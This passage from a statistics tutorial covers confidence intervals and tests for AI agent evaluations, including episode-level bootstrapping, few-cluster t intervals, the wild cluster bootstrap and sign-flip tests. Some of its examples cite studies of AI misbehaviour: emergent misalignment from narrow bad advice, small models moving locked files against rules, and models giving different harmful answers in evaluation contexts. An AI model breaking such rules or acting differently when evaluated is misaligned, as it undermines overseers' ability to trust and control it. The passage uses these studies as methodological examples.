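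Results on a single task can vary much more between attempts than the average over 500 tasks. The same configuration solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, describes a task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started from the same state each time. That task was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

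Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, each agent needs about nine runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two agents at the 5% level. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs per agent. These numbers again apply to comparisons on the same 500 tasks.

One way to reduce the randomness is to set the temperature, which controls how freely a language model samples, to zero. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study and can turn variation within questions into variation between them. Suppose the chance of a correct answer to a true/false question is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Behaviour also changed on the repair tasks, where DeepSWE-preview's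 score in a simpler framework fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. The runs still differed from one another.

### Thousands of answers from a few prompts

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies why training a language model on narrow bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf samples many answers to each prompt but treats the prompt as the independent unit. One set of 5,200 answers comes from only 8 prompts, another of 2,100 from 83, and a third of 670 from 52.

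Nadaf warns that counting answers separately shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of answers per prompt. For the first set, that factor is √650, or about 25. This is the worst case, where all answers to a prompt agree completely. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the factor would be about 14.

The 2,100 answers also form clusters of very unequal size. In each of three training runs, eight prompts received 50 answers each and the other 75 received four each, so the eight supplied 1,200 of the answers. If ρ were 0.3, a plain average over all answers would have a design effect of 28, compared with 8 for equal clusters. Nadaf avoids this by averaging within each prompt first.

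One analysis in the study used a finer unit, and correcting for correlation weakens its conclusion. The analysis tested whether an edit to the model had a selective effect, using 195 test items from 75 prompts. Counting the items separately, Nadaf could detect effects as small as 0.335 standard deviations and so could rule out an effect larger than 0.4. If items from the same prompt are nearly redundant, the smallest detectable effect rises to as much as 0.335 × √(195 / 75) = 0.54. Nadaf therefore concludes only that the test found no significant effect.

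## Computing an interval by resampling whole episodes

The variance formulas so far apply to averages. Researchers also report ratios, correlations and comparisons between effects, many of which have no convenient variance formula. The bootstrap avoids the need for one by treating the collected data as a stand-in for the population, drawing many artificial datasets from them, and measuring how much the statistic varies across those datasets. The episode-level bootstrap builds each dataset by drawing whole episodes.

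For a claim about the eight mazes in the log, the researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Compute the statistic on the real log. Here it is the accuracy, 0.60.
2. In each maze, draw ten episodes at random, with replacement, from the ten recorded there. Some episodes will come up twice or more and others not at all.
3. Keep all 25 decisions of every drawn episode. If an episode comes up twice, include all its decisions twice.
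4. Recompute the whole statistic on the resulting 80 episodes, with the same code as in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 2,000 times and save each result.
6. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

If she uses the test data to make any choice, such as setting a threshold, she should make that choice again in step 4. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty the choice adds.

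### Why single decisions won't do

If she drew 2,000 single decisions instead, each artificial log would mix decisions from all the episodes, and the draws would be independent. The variance of the accuracy would be 0.24 / 2,000, which gives a standard error of 0.011, the same as in her draft. A bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance just as a row-level test does, so Nadaf's rule is "We resample the cluster and never the row".

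Drawing whole episodes preserves whatever dependence exists inside them, so she doesn't need to estimate an intraclass correlation or work out how quickly agreement fades with distance between junctions. The episodes must still be independent of one another within each maze.

*Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) compared bootstrap methods under two models. One, the random-effects model, adds a shared effect to every observation in a cluster, as the maze calculation did. Resampling whole clusters gave consistent variance estimates under both models, meaning that the estimates approach the true variance as the data grow. A method that resamples residuals, the deviations from fitted values, was consistent under the other model but not under the random-effects model.

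Resampling whole episodes requires a log that records which episode each decision came from. For one experiment, Nadaf had only the overall rates and could not run a cluster bootstrap. Nadaf instead used a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, with n set to the 52 prompts rather than the 670 answers. This in effect assumes that all answers to the same prompt agree, so the interval is probably too wide.

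### Episodes of different lengths

The maze episodes all have 25 decisions, but suppose another agent succeeds at 2 of 10 decisions in one episode, 9 of 10 in a second and 30 of 40 in a third. The pooled rate is 41/60 = 0.683, and the mean of the three episode rates is (0.20 + 0.90 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.617. Both are correct, but the pooled rate estimates the chance that a randomly chosen decision succeeds, and the mean of rates estimates the expected success rate in a randomly chosen episode.

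The choice also changes what happens in each resample:

| Episodes drawn | Decisions | Pooled rate | Mean of episode rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third (as observed) | 60 | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| First, first, third | 60 | 0.567 | 0.383 |
| First, second, second | 30 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Second, third, third | 90 | 0.767 | 0.800 |

Each resample has three episodes, but the number of decisions varies, so the pooled rate must be the resample's successes divided by its own number of decisions. Dividing by the original 60 would give the last row a success rate of 69/60, or 115%.

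The mean of rates also requires each drawn copy of an episode to have its own label. If the code groups decisions by their original episode label, the two copies of the first episode merge into one, and the second row becomes (0.20 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.475 instead of 0.383.

The pooled rate suits a claim about decisions, such as how often an agent breaks a rule per attempt. It also handles episodes with no attempts, which have no rate of their own. The mean of rates is better when episode length is incidental, or when a lost agent wanders for hundreds of steps and would otherwise dominate the result. Similarly, *Microglial depletion disrupts normal functional development of adult-born neurons*, a study of mice, gave each animal equal weight by drawing 100 nerve-cell branches from every selected mouse. The number of branches imaged in each mouse had depended partly on how densely a virus labelled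 them.

### Which levels to resample

The population in the claim determines which units to draw. If the variance components assumed for the maze log are right, each scheme would give roughly the following standard error:

| What she draws | Bootstrap standard error | Correct value for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 0.011 | None of her claims |
| Episodes, within each maze | 0.022 | 0.023, these eight mazes |
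| Episodes, from all 80 together | 0.026 | 0.023, these eight mazes |
| Whole mazes | 0.042 | 0.045, new mazes |
| Whole mazes, then episodes within them | 0.048 | 0.045, new mazes |

Drawing from all 80 episodes together lets the number from each maze vary, so one resample might contain 14 episodes from an easy maze and six from a hard one, even though the experiment always runs ten per maze. Drawing ten episodes from each maze removes this variation. *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* applied the same principle to how long animals stay at a food patch, separating the data by experimental environment before drawing animals, sessions and patches within each one.

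The standard error from drawing within mazes is slightly too small because the bootstrap divides the squared deviations by the number of units, ten, while an unbiased variance estimate would divide by nine. Multiplying the standard error by √(10/9) corrects this. For whole mazes the factor is √(8/7), but having only eight mazes also causes more serious problems.

The last row of the table is a two-stage bootstrap. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) recommends it when the data were collected by sampling at both levels, since resampling should imitate how the data arose. VUMC's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* also describes resampling at every level as a way to imitate the data, but notes arguments for sampling with replacement only at the top level.

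The variance calculation supports drawing only the mazes with replacement, not the episodes within them. A maze's recorded accuracy already includes chance variation from the ten episodes run there. Drawing whole mazes carries that variation into the result, giving a variance of about 0.00179. Redrawing the episodes counts that variation again and adds another 0.00049. If the mazes didn't differ at all, nearly all the variance would come from the episodes, and redrawing them would roughly double it. With only eight mazes, the extra variance happens to offset the shortfall from dividing by eight instead of seven, but she shouldn't rely on the two errors cancelling.

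Redrawing observations within the sampled clusters can also distort the statistic itself. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) points out that this second stage can select the same observation twice within a cluster. The copies agree perfectly, which raises the estimated intraclass correlation, especially in small clusters. The paper recommends resampling only the top-level units, even when the data have three levels.

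Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a two-stage bootstrap on crossed data. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants asked language models exam questions, repeating each question 50 times, and many questions were shared between participants. Ding measured the rank correlation between how consistently a model answered and whether its most common answer was correct. For the main intervals, Ding resampled participants and then questions within each participant. This ignores the sharing of questions between participants, so Ding also computed intervals by resampling questions alone.

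The intervals for all twelve correlations stayed above zero under both methods, but their widths differed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two-stage intervals were 1.0 to 1.4 times as wide as those from drawing questions. The second stage alone could account for the extra width, since doubling a variance multiplies the width by 1.41. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the two-stage intervals were 1.6 to 3.2 times as wide, which suggests that results really did vary between participants.

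### Turning the resamples into an interval

The percentile interval in step 6 is the simplest choice. It always stays within the statistic's possible range, and it can be asymmetric when the statistic's distribution is skewed. However, it does not correct for bias or fully account for skewness, so it can miss the true value too often when there are few episodes.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval takes its limits from different percentiles of the same resamples. One adjustment depends on the share of resampled values below the observed one. If that share is 55% rather than 50%, this adjustment moves the limits from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to about the 4.4th and 98.6th. A second adjustment allows the standard error to change with the true value. Analysts usually estimate this second adjustment by leaving out one episode at a time.

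The bootstrap-t interval requires a standard error in every resample. For resample b, the researcher computes

t_b = (resampled estimate − observed estimate) / standard error in that resample.

If q_low and q_high are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these values, the interval runs from

observed estimate − q_high × SE to observed estimate − q_low × SE,

where SE is the standard error from the real log. The percentiles swap ends because a resampled estimate above the observed one corresponds to an observed estimate above the truth. Every standard error must itself allow for the clusters, as Miller's formula does for a mean.

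Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) compared these methods in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, using simulated regressions with 5 to 30 clusters. A test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. Tests that ignored the clusters rejected it 43% to 50% of the time. Drawing whole clusters and using the bootstrap-t lowered the rate to about 8%, while BCa did no better than the usual clustered standard error without a bootstrap.

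The percentile interval is usually adequate with several dozen episodes and a rate well away from 0 and 1. With fewer episodes, the bootstrap-t is worth the extra work if a reliable standard error is available. If the two intervals differ noticeably, the episodes are probably too few or too uneven for the percentile interval.

No resampling method helps when the event never occurred. In one experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, a model that reasoned before acting moved a locked file in none of 114 tests, which came from 68 episodes. Every resample would contain zero such moves, so the interval would run from 0 to 0. An exact binomial calculation is more useful. If the episodes are independent, it gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/68), or 4.3%, on the share of episodes with any such move.

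Using more resamples reduces only the random error from resampling and cannot make up for having too few episodes. For a roughly normal statistic, each end of a 95% percentile interval has a random error of about 2.7/√B standard errors, where B is the number of resamples. With 2,000 resamples, this is 0.06 standard errors, or about 0.0014 for a maze standard error of 0.023. With 10,000, the maze figure falls to 0.0006. Cameron and his co-authors used 399 resamples in their simulations, where this error averages out, but recommend 999 or more for a single analysis.

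### Conditions that share a seed

When two conditions use the same starting points, the researcher should resample the starting points and keep both runs from each one. If seed 17 is drawn twice, both conditions' runs from seed 17 enter the resample twice. Resampling each condition separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

Mouseli and Moayedi resampled whole episodes to test whether a language model's written reasoning helps it avoid locked files. Their episodes lasted at most eight turns. Three times in each episode, a background job reversed the lock on a random file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. In one condition the model issued commands directly. In the others it reasoned before each command, and the prompt either kept its earlier reasoning or removed some or all of it. They ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B, both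 small open models. Episodes with the same seed started from the same state in every condition.

The violation rate was the number of commands aimed at locked files divided by the number of attempts to move or delete a file that was still in place. It was recomputed as a ratio of sums in every resample. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 130 of 570 attempts, or 22.8% (interval 19.5% to 26.2%). When it reasoned but kept no earlier reasoning, it broke the rule in 14 of 737, or 1.9% (1.0% to 3.0%). When it also kept its earlier reasoning, the rate fell only to 1.4%.

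Generating reasoning reduced violations by 20.9 percentage points, and retaining it reduced them by 0.5. Mouseli and Moayedi divided the retention effect by the generation effect in each resample and took the 95th percentile of the ratios as an upper limit. For Qwen3-8B the limit was 7.6%, which is strong evidence that retention mattered much less than generation in these short episodes. For Qwen3.5-9B it was 44%, so the evidence was weaker. They did not report the ratio when the generation effect was close to zero, because dividing by a number that might be zero gives unstable results.

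Resampling episodes made little difference to the interval for the direct condition. The ordinary formula for 570 independent attempts gives 19.4% to 26.3%, almost the same as the bootstrap interval. There was only about one attempt per episode, so the design effect was close to 1.

Pairing by seed didn't narrow the intervals much either. In a sixteen-turn version, the violation rate was 28.5% (24.8% to 32.1%) without reasoning and 4.6% (2.7% to 6.6%) with it. If the two conditions were independent, the difference would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points. The paired interval, 19.9 to 28.0 points, has nearly the same margin. Two runs that begin in the same state soon diverge, so a violation in one does little to predict a violation in the other.

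Pairing helped more when both conditions used the same saved histories. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B about file locks whose status had changed since the history last stated it, and scored how well its answers separated locked from unlocked files. The score was 0.28 (0.22 to 0.34) without reasoning and 0.77 (0.70 to 0.82) with it. The paired interval for the difference was 0.42 to 0.55, about a quarter narrower than two independent samples would give.

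For some comparisons, they also randomly reversed the sign of each episode's difference to obtain a p-value. When there were few violations, this test sometimes failed to reject the null hypothesis even though the percentile interval excluded zero.

### Statistics that compare decisions across episodes

The metric for those answers is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a locked file, receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC of 0.28 is worse than guessing because the answers favoured the outdated state.

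Most of the pairs in this calculation contain cases from different episodes, so the AUROC is not an average of episode results. In each resample, the analyst should pool all the decisions from the drawn episodes and compute one AUROC. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes this procedure for diagnostic tests on pigs, where each subject contributes several observations. Averaging a separate AUROC for each episode would estimate a different quantity, and the AUROC is undefined for an episode in which every turn was to the left.

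A pooled AUROC can reflect differences between mazes rather than between junctions. In the earlier example, a probe that detects only which maze the agent is in would have a pooled AUROC of 0.60, but only 0.50 within each maze. The bootstrap gives a valid interval for either AUROC, so the researcher has to choose the one that fits her claim.

### Splitting probe data and choosing what stays fixed

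The split between a probe's fitting data and test data must also follow episodes, because activations at neighbouring junctions are often nearly identical. If junction 7 of an episode is in the fitting data and junction 8 is in the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the episode. To support a claim about new mazes, the researcher should hold out whole mazes, because a probe can also learn a maze's quirks.

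Resampling episodes before splitting them can put copies of the same episode in both the fitting and test sets. Suppose she draws 80 episodes with replacement, divides the draws into five groups, fits the probe on four and tests it on the fifth. The chance that a test episode also has a copy among the 64 fitting draws is 1 − (79/80)⁶⁴, or 55%. She should assign the original episodes to the fitting and test sets first and resample within each set, or at least keep all copies of an episode together. Each copy therefore needs a new label for calculating episode rates and its original label for splitting the data.

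She must also decide whether to refit the probe on each resample. If she fits it once and resamples only the test episodes, the interval describes how accurate that probe would be on other episodes. If she also resamples the fitting episodes and refits each time, the interval also reflects how much the probe's accuracy varies with the episodes used to fit it. Refitting can take a lot of computing. It also introduces a small bias, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct episodes, so refitted probes tend to be slightly less accurate than the original. Either choice is defensible if she reports it, but neither interval includes the variation from retraining the agent.

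Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-JEPA*, separated these sources of uncertainty in a test of an agent that operates a phone. Their model scores every available tap, scroll or text entry and chooses the one with the highest score. They trained it from three random seeds and tested it on recorded phone sessions. At each step the model received the screen and the true history, and had to choose the recorded action. One of the test sets had 3,858 steps in 716 episodes.

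The intervals come from drawing the 716 episodes with replacement 2,000 times, keeping every step of each drawn episode. Given only the user's overall goal, the best of the three trained models chose correctly 60.99% of the time, with an interval of 58.95% to 62.97%. Treating the steps as independent would give a margin of 1.5 points instead of 2.0, so the design effect was about 1.7. Steps in the same episode are probably correlated because they share apps and a goal. The model's own earlier mistakes can't explain the correlation, because every step began from the true history.

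Wang and colleagues also averaged the three models' accuracies, using the same resampled episodes for all three. The average was 60.12%, with an interval of 58.45% to 61.85%. This interval accounts for variation in the test episodes for these three models, but not for variation from training. The separate accuracies were 60.26%, 59.10% and 60.99%, and an interval based only on these three values had a margin of 2.37 points. As a rough guide, adding the variances from episodes and training would raise the standard error of the average from about 0.87 to 1.03 points, though three models are too few to estimate the training variance well.

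The study's main text reports the third model, which had the highest accuracy on every test set, so its interval is centred 0.87 points above the three-model average. Wang and colleagues made most of their design choices using this test set, although they checked some of them on 137 other episodes. Any advantage from choosing the best design on these episodes would carry over into every resample, so the interval cannot account for it.

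### Signs of a faulty interval

If an interval keeps shrinking as the agent logs more steps per episode, it was probably computed as if the steps were independent. With 250 decisions per maze episode instead of 25, the standard error from resampling individual decisions would fall from 0.011 to 0.0035. The correct standard error for these eight mazes would fall only from 0.023 to 0.021, assuming that each episode's effect lasts for the whole episode.

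The researcher can check her code without running the agent again. If she duplicates every row of the log under its original episode label, a percentile interval computed by resampling whole episodes should not change, apart from random variation from resampling, but one computed by resampling single rows will shrink by a factor of √2. She can also count the decisions in each resample. If the episodes have different lengths but every resample contains exactly the same number of decisions, the code is resampling rows instead of episodes.

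She should also plot the resampled values. Separate clumps often mean that one or two unusual episodes dominate the result, so the interval depends mostly on how often they are drawn. A centre far from the observed value suggests a biased statistic or an error such as merged copies. If the probe is much more accurate in the resamples than in the original analysis, copies of the same episode may be in both the fitting and test data. The code should also count resamples in which the statistic is undefined, such as an AUROC when every drawn turn is to the left. Many programs drop these silently, and the remaining resamples no longer represent what another experiment might produce.

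## Intervals and tests with only a few environments or seeds

For a claim about new mazes, the researcher's 2,000 decisions reduce to eight numbers, one accuracy per maze. Suppose they are 0.42, 0.46, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.128, so the standard error is 0.128/√8 = 0.045, as before.

The normal interval calculated earlier (0.51 to 0.69) and the interval from resampling whole mazes (about 0.52 to 0.68) both exclude 0.50, the accuracy of guessing. But properly accounting for having only eight mazes moves the lower limit below 0.50.

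### How the bootstrap fails

With three clusters, such as three training seeds, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval contains the true value only 75% of the time if results fall symmetrically around that value. Three draws with replacement can produce only ten different resamples. All three draws land on the lowest result with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs exactly from the lowest result to the highest. It misses the true value when all three results lie on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time.

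For the three trained models in *GUI-JEPA*, a bootstrap over the seeds would give an interval of 59.10% to 60.99%. The margin of 2.37 points quoted earlier, which accounts for having only three seeds, gives 57.75% to 62.48%.

With more clusters, the number of resamples soon stops being the main problem, but two errors remain. For a mean of G equal clusters, the bootstrap standard error is still too small, by the factor of √((G − 1)/G) described earlier. The percentiles also behave like those of a normal distribution, which, unlike the t distribution, doesn't allow for uncertainty in the standard error itself.

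| Clusters | Distinct resamples | Bootstrap width as a share of the t interval's | Actual coverage of a "95%" bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 37% | 75% |
| 4 | 35 | 53% | 81% |
| 5 | 126 | 63% | 85% |
| 8 | 6,435 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | about 69 billion | 91% | 93% |

The last two columns assume that both the cluster results and the resampled means are normally distributed. The intervals usually perform worse when results are skewed. Miller's clustered standard error has the same two faults when used with a multiplier of 1.96, because it equals the bootstrap standard error when clusters are the same size.

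Some comparisons in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations between language models, use a bootstrap with only five clusters, each a pairing of models. Resampling the pairings, and then the conversations within each, gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling conversations alone. The wider intervals are an improvement, but the variance added by resampling conversations within pairings is not guaranteed to offset the shortfall in variance from having only five pairings.

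### A t interval on the cluster results

The simplest remedy is to analyse the cluster results as if they were the whole dataset:

1. Compute the statistic separately in each cluster.
2. Take the mean and standard deviation of the G results, dividing the squared deviations by G − 1.
3. Divide the standard deviation by √G to get the standard error.
4. Multiply it by the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. This is 12.71 for two clusters, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five, 2.36 for eight and 2.09 for twenty.

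For the mazes, the interval is 0.60 ± 2.36 × 0.045, or 0.49 to 0.71. The corresponding p-value against 0.50 is 0.063, compared with 0.027 from the normal distribution.

Ibragimov and Müller showed in 2010 that this method can be used with any statistic that can be computed within a cluster, such as a regression slope or an AUROC. The cluster results must be independent, roughly normal and centred on the same value, but they need not be equally precise. Under those conditions, a 5% test has a false positive rate of at most 5%, even if some mazes have far fewer episodes than others. The method can't handle a treatment that varies only between clusters, because then no single cluster contains the comparison.

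The t interval's weakest assumption is normality. In an earlier example, the probe scored 0.90 in two mazes and 0.50 in the other six. Suppose the generator makes a maze of the first kind a quarter of the time, so the true average is 0.60. One experiment in ten will draw eight mazes where the probe fails and produce a very narrow interval around 0.50. The t interval covers the true average about 90% of the time, and the researcher gets no warning in the experiments where the interval fails worst.

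The same can happen with training seeds. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* describes an agent that succeeded on 36% of tasks with one training seed and produced severely degenerate output with another. The 95% interval across seeds ran from −0.13 to 0.65. A success rate can't be negative, so the t calculation fits these data badly. Cutting the interval off at zero would make it look more sensible but no more informative. Readers can learn more from the separate results, including the run that collapsed.

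Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to t intervals for another reason, their width. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal distribution for averages of many observations.) They simulated comparisons between two models on as few as three questions, each marked right or wrong. The t intervals for the difference covered the truth more often than normal intervals did, but with few questions the t intervals were more than 1 wide, which Bowyer et al. consider useless. A maze accuracy averages 250 decisions, so its distribution is much closer to normal than that of a single right or wrong answer.

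Their objection does apply when each environment gives only one pass-or-fail result. If an agent passes in all eight environments, the t interval and the bootstrap interval both contain only the value 100%. The Wilson interval, which performed well in their simulations of independent questions, runs from 68% to 100%.

### Regressions with few clusters

Unequal clusters and regressions with several predictors need a more general version of the same correction. The usual cluster-robust standard error adds up the residuals in each cluster, squares the sums, and combines them. With few clusters it is too small, because each cluster pulls the fitted line towards itself, which shrinks its own residuals.

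A bias-reduced standard error, often labelled CR2 in software, works as follows:

1. Fit the regression and collect the residuals by cluster.
2. Enlarge each cluster's residuals according to how strongly that cluster influences the fit.
3. Compute the cluster-robust variance from the enlarged residuals.
4. Calculate degrees of freedom for the particular coefficient, and use the t distribution with that number.

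Steps 2 and 4 require a provisional assumption about the variances, usually that observations are independent and have equal variance. The correction is exact if that assumption holds and is usually still useful if it doesn't. For a plain mean of equal clusters, the result is the t interval with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

The degrees of freedom can be much lower than the number of clusters suggests. Suppose the researcher switches a memory module on in some mazes and off in the rest. With four mazes in each group, she has six degrees of freedom. With two on and six off, she has 1.7, and the multiplier rises from 2.4 to about 5, because two mazes give almost no information about how much results vary when the module is on. With only one on, she can't estimate that variation at all.

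### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every resample and changes the signs of the residuals instead. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller developed it for regressions with few clusters. To test whether a coefficient is zero:

1. Fit the regression and compute the coefficient's t-statistic with a cluster-robust standard error.
2. Fit it again with the coefficient forced to zero, and save the fitted values and residuals.
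3. For each cluster, draw +1 or −1 at random and multiply all of that cluster's residuals by it. Add the results to the fitted values to create an artificial set of outcomes.
4. Run the full regression on the artificial outcomes and compute the t-statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large in absolute value as the real one.

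Multiplying all the residuals in a cluster by the same sign preserves their dependence. The method assumes that clusters are independent and that reversing the signs of a cluster's residuals gives an equally plausible dataset. In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, the method brought the false rejection rate close to the intended 5%.

With five clusters there are only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, and each has a mirror image that gives the same absolute t-statistic when the null value is zero. Webb proposed drawing from six equally likely weights, ±√1.5, ±1 and ±√0.5, instead of two. These also have mean 0 and variance 1, and they give 6⁵ = 7,776 patterns. This makes the p-value less coarse, but the data still come from only five clusters.

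With around twenty clusters, a strong result can remain statistically significant after the correction. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) grouped its data into 22 tasks, each with several paraphrases, languages and model runs. The wild bootstrap raised the p-value for its main coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared two kinds of change to the questions given to agents built on ten language models, which form the study's ten clusters. Some changes affected the wording, such as paraphrases, and others affected the presentation, such as reordering or added distractions. Averaged over 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method, wording changes altered the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes.

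Zhang and Guo then asked whether this gap was larger for more accurate agents and on benchmarks whose problems can be solved in several ways. The ordinary clustered t-statistics were 1.98 and 1.80. The first is just significant against a normal distribution (p = 0.048). The wild bootstrap with models as clusters gave p = 0.126 and 0.165, and clustering by the seven model families also gave non-significant results. They therefore present both as descriptive patterns.

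These tests concern how the gap varies. To test whether the 19.69-point gap exists, Zhang and Guo used a t-test that treated the 68 combinations as independent (t = 9.58). A rough check is to assume the worst case, in which all combinations for a model agree completely and the 10 models contribute equally. The t-statistic would then fall to 9.58 × √(10/68) = 3.7, with a p-value of about 0.005, so the gap would probably still be statistically significant. The same calculation with seven families gives t = 3.1 and p = 0.02.

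The average size of the gap is less certain. It was 11.10 points across the 48 combinations that did not involve the Qwen family, which implies an average of about 40 points across the 20 Qwen combinations. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many Qwen combinations the study included.

### When the methods disagree

The wild bootstrap can fail in the opposite direction. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects students' work on mathematics problems, the wild bootstrap gave p-values near 1 for three subsets of the data. The researchers traced this to a lack of usable residual variation within clusters and treated the three p-values as uninformative. In the fourth subset, the wild bootstrap gave p = 0.995 and the ordinary clustered test gave p = 0.997.

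*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot with 20 test items and 84 generated answers per item. For one coefficient concerning harmful answers, the ordinary clustered test gave p = 0.025, while a bootstrap that drew whole items and recomputed the t-statistic gave p = 0.18. The coefficient kept its sign in 99.5% of resamples, but some resamples had so few harmful answers that the standard error became unstable. The researchers kept p = 0.025 as their main result.

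Their diagnosis of the bootstrap is plausible, but rare events concentrated in a few of 20 items also undermine the test they kept. The coefficient's stable sign is weak support, because it comes from the same resampling of few items. It would be better to describe the evidence for this coefficient as suggestive and report both p-values. Choosing the test before seeing the results would have avoided the suspicion that it was chosen for its smaller p-value. An analyst who expects rare events could plan to compare one average difference per item, which requires no regression in each resample.

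### Sign-flip tests and the smallest possible p-value

A sign-flip test needs no standard error at all:

1. Subtract the null value from each cluster's result. In a paired comparison, take the difference between the two conditions in each cluster.
2. Compute the mean of these G differences.
3. Reverse the signs of the differences in every possible combination, 2^G in all, and compute the mean each time.
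4. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The maze accuracies differ from 0.50 by −0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.30. Of the 256 combinations of signs, 22 give a mean of 0.10 or more in either direction, so p = 22/256 = 0.086. If she repeats the test with other null values and keeps those that it doesn't reject at the 5% level, she gets an interval from 0.49 to 0.71, almost the same as the t interval. For a plain mean of equal clusters, this test is equivalent to a wild bootstrap that imposes the null and uses every pattern of +1 and −1.

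The test is exact if the differences are independent and symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. In a paired comparison, symmetry follows if the two conditions are interchangeable, because swapping their labels reverses the sign of the difference. In a test against a fixed value such as 0.50, symmetry is an extra assumption, and a few mazes with very high accuracy would violate it.

The observed combination and its mirror image always count towards the p-value, so a two-sided test can never give less than 2/2^G:

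| Clusters | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

With five environments, this test can't give a result that is significant at the 5% level, however large the effect, so a study that uses it needs at least six. A t-test can give a much smaller p-value with five, but only because it assumes a normal distribution, and five results are too few to confirm that assumption.

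A one-sided test halves these values, and five results in the same direction then give 0.031. This is legitimate only if the researcher fixed the direction beforehand. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, fixed it before repeating an experiment on a new group of 199 people. They had previously found that a model trained to match distant periods of a person's sensor records lost information about that person's current behaviour. The predicted loss appeared with all five training seeds. But the five models learned from the same people, so their agreement mainly rules out luck in training as the explanation. Judging whether the effect extends to other people requires accounting for variation among participants, and Mahmood and colleagues resampled both seeds and participants for their intervals.

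Intervals and tests are much less limited with twelve clusters than with only a few. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 16 language-model agents jobs to send to two simulated servers. One server came back into service while a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Some groups received a 69-word description of how the server could recover, and others received a reminder of similar length about rules they already had. The experiment ran 12 matched environment seeds in each condition and compared conditions seed by seed.

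The description reduced missed deadlines by 29.2 percentage points with one model and 36.5 with another. Missed deadlines fell on all 12 seeds with each model, so a sign-flip test would give a p-value of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. Ezaki and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which gave a 97.5% interval of 26.6 to 32.0 points for the first model. With 12 seeds, a t interval would be roughly a fifth wider, from about 26 to 32.5, but the difference is too small to matter. The seeds vary the draws within one simulated design, so neither the test nor the intervals account for other kinds of server failure.

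### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model supplies the information that a few clusters lack by making an explicit assumption about how much clusters differ. The clustered model used by Bowyer and colleagues has the following parts, restated here for the mazes:

1. Each maze has its own true accuracy, and the number of correct predictions there follows a binomial distribution.
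2. The maze accuracies come from a beta distribution with mean θ, the accuracy over all mazes, and a concentration d. The correlation between two decisions in the same maze is 1/(d + 1), so a large d means that mazes are alike.
3. A prior distribution describes which values of θ and d are plausible before seeing the data.
4. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of the posterior for θ is a credible interval.

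If the model and priors are right, θ lies in that interval with 95% probability. The model treats decisions in the same maze as independent given the maze's accuracy. A fuller version would add a level for episodes.

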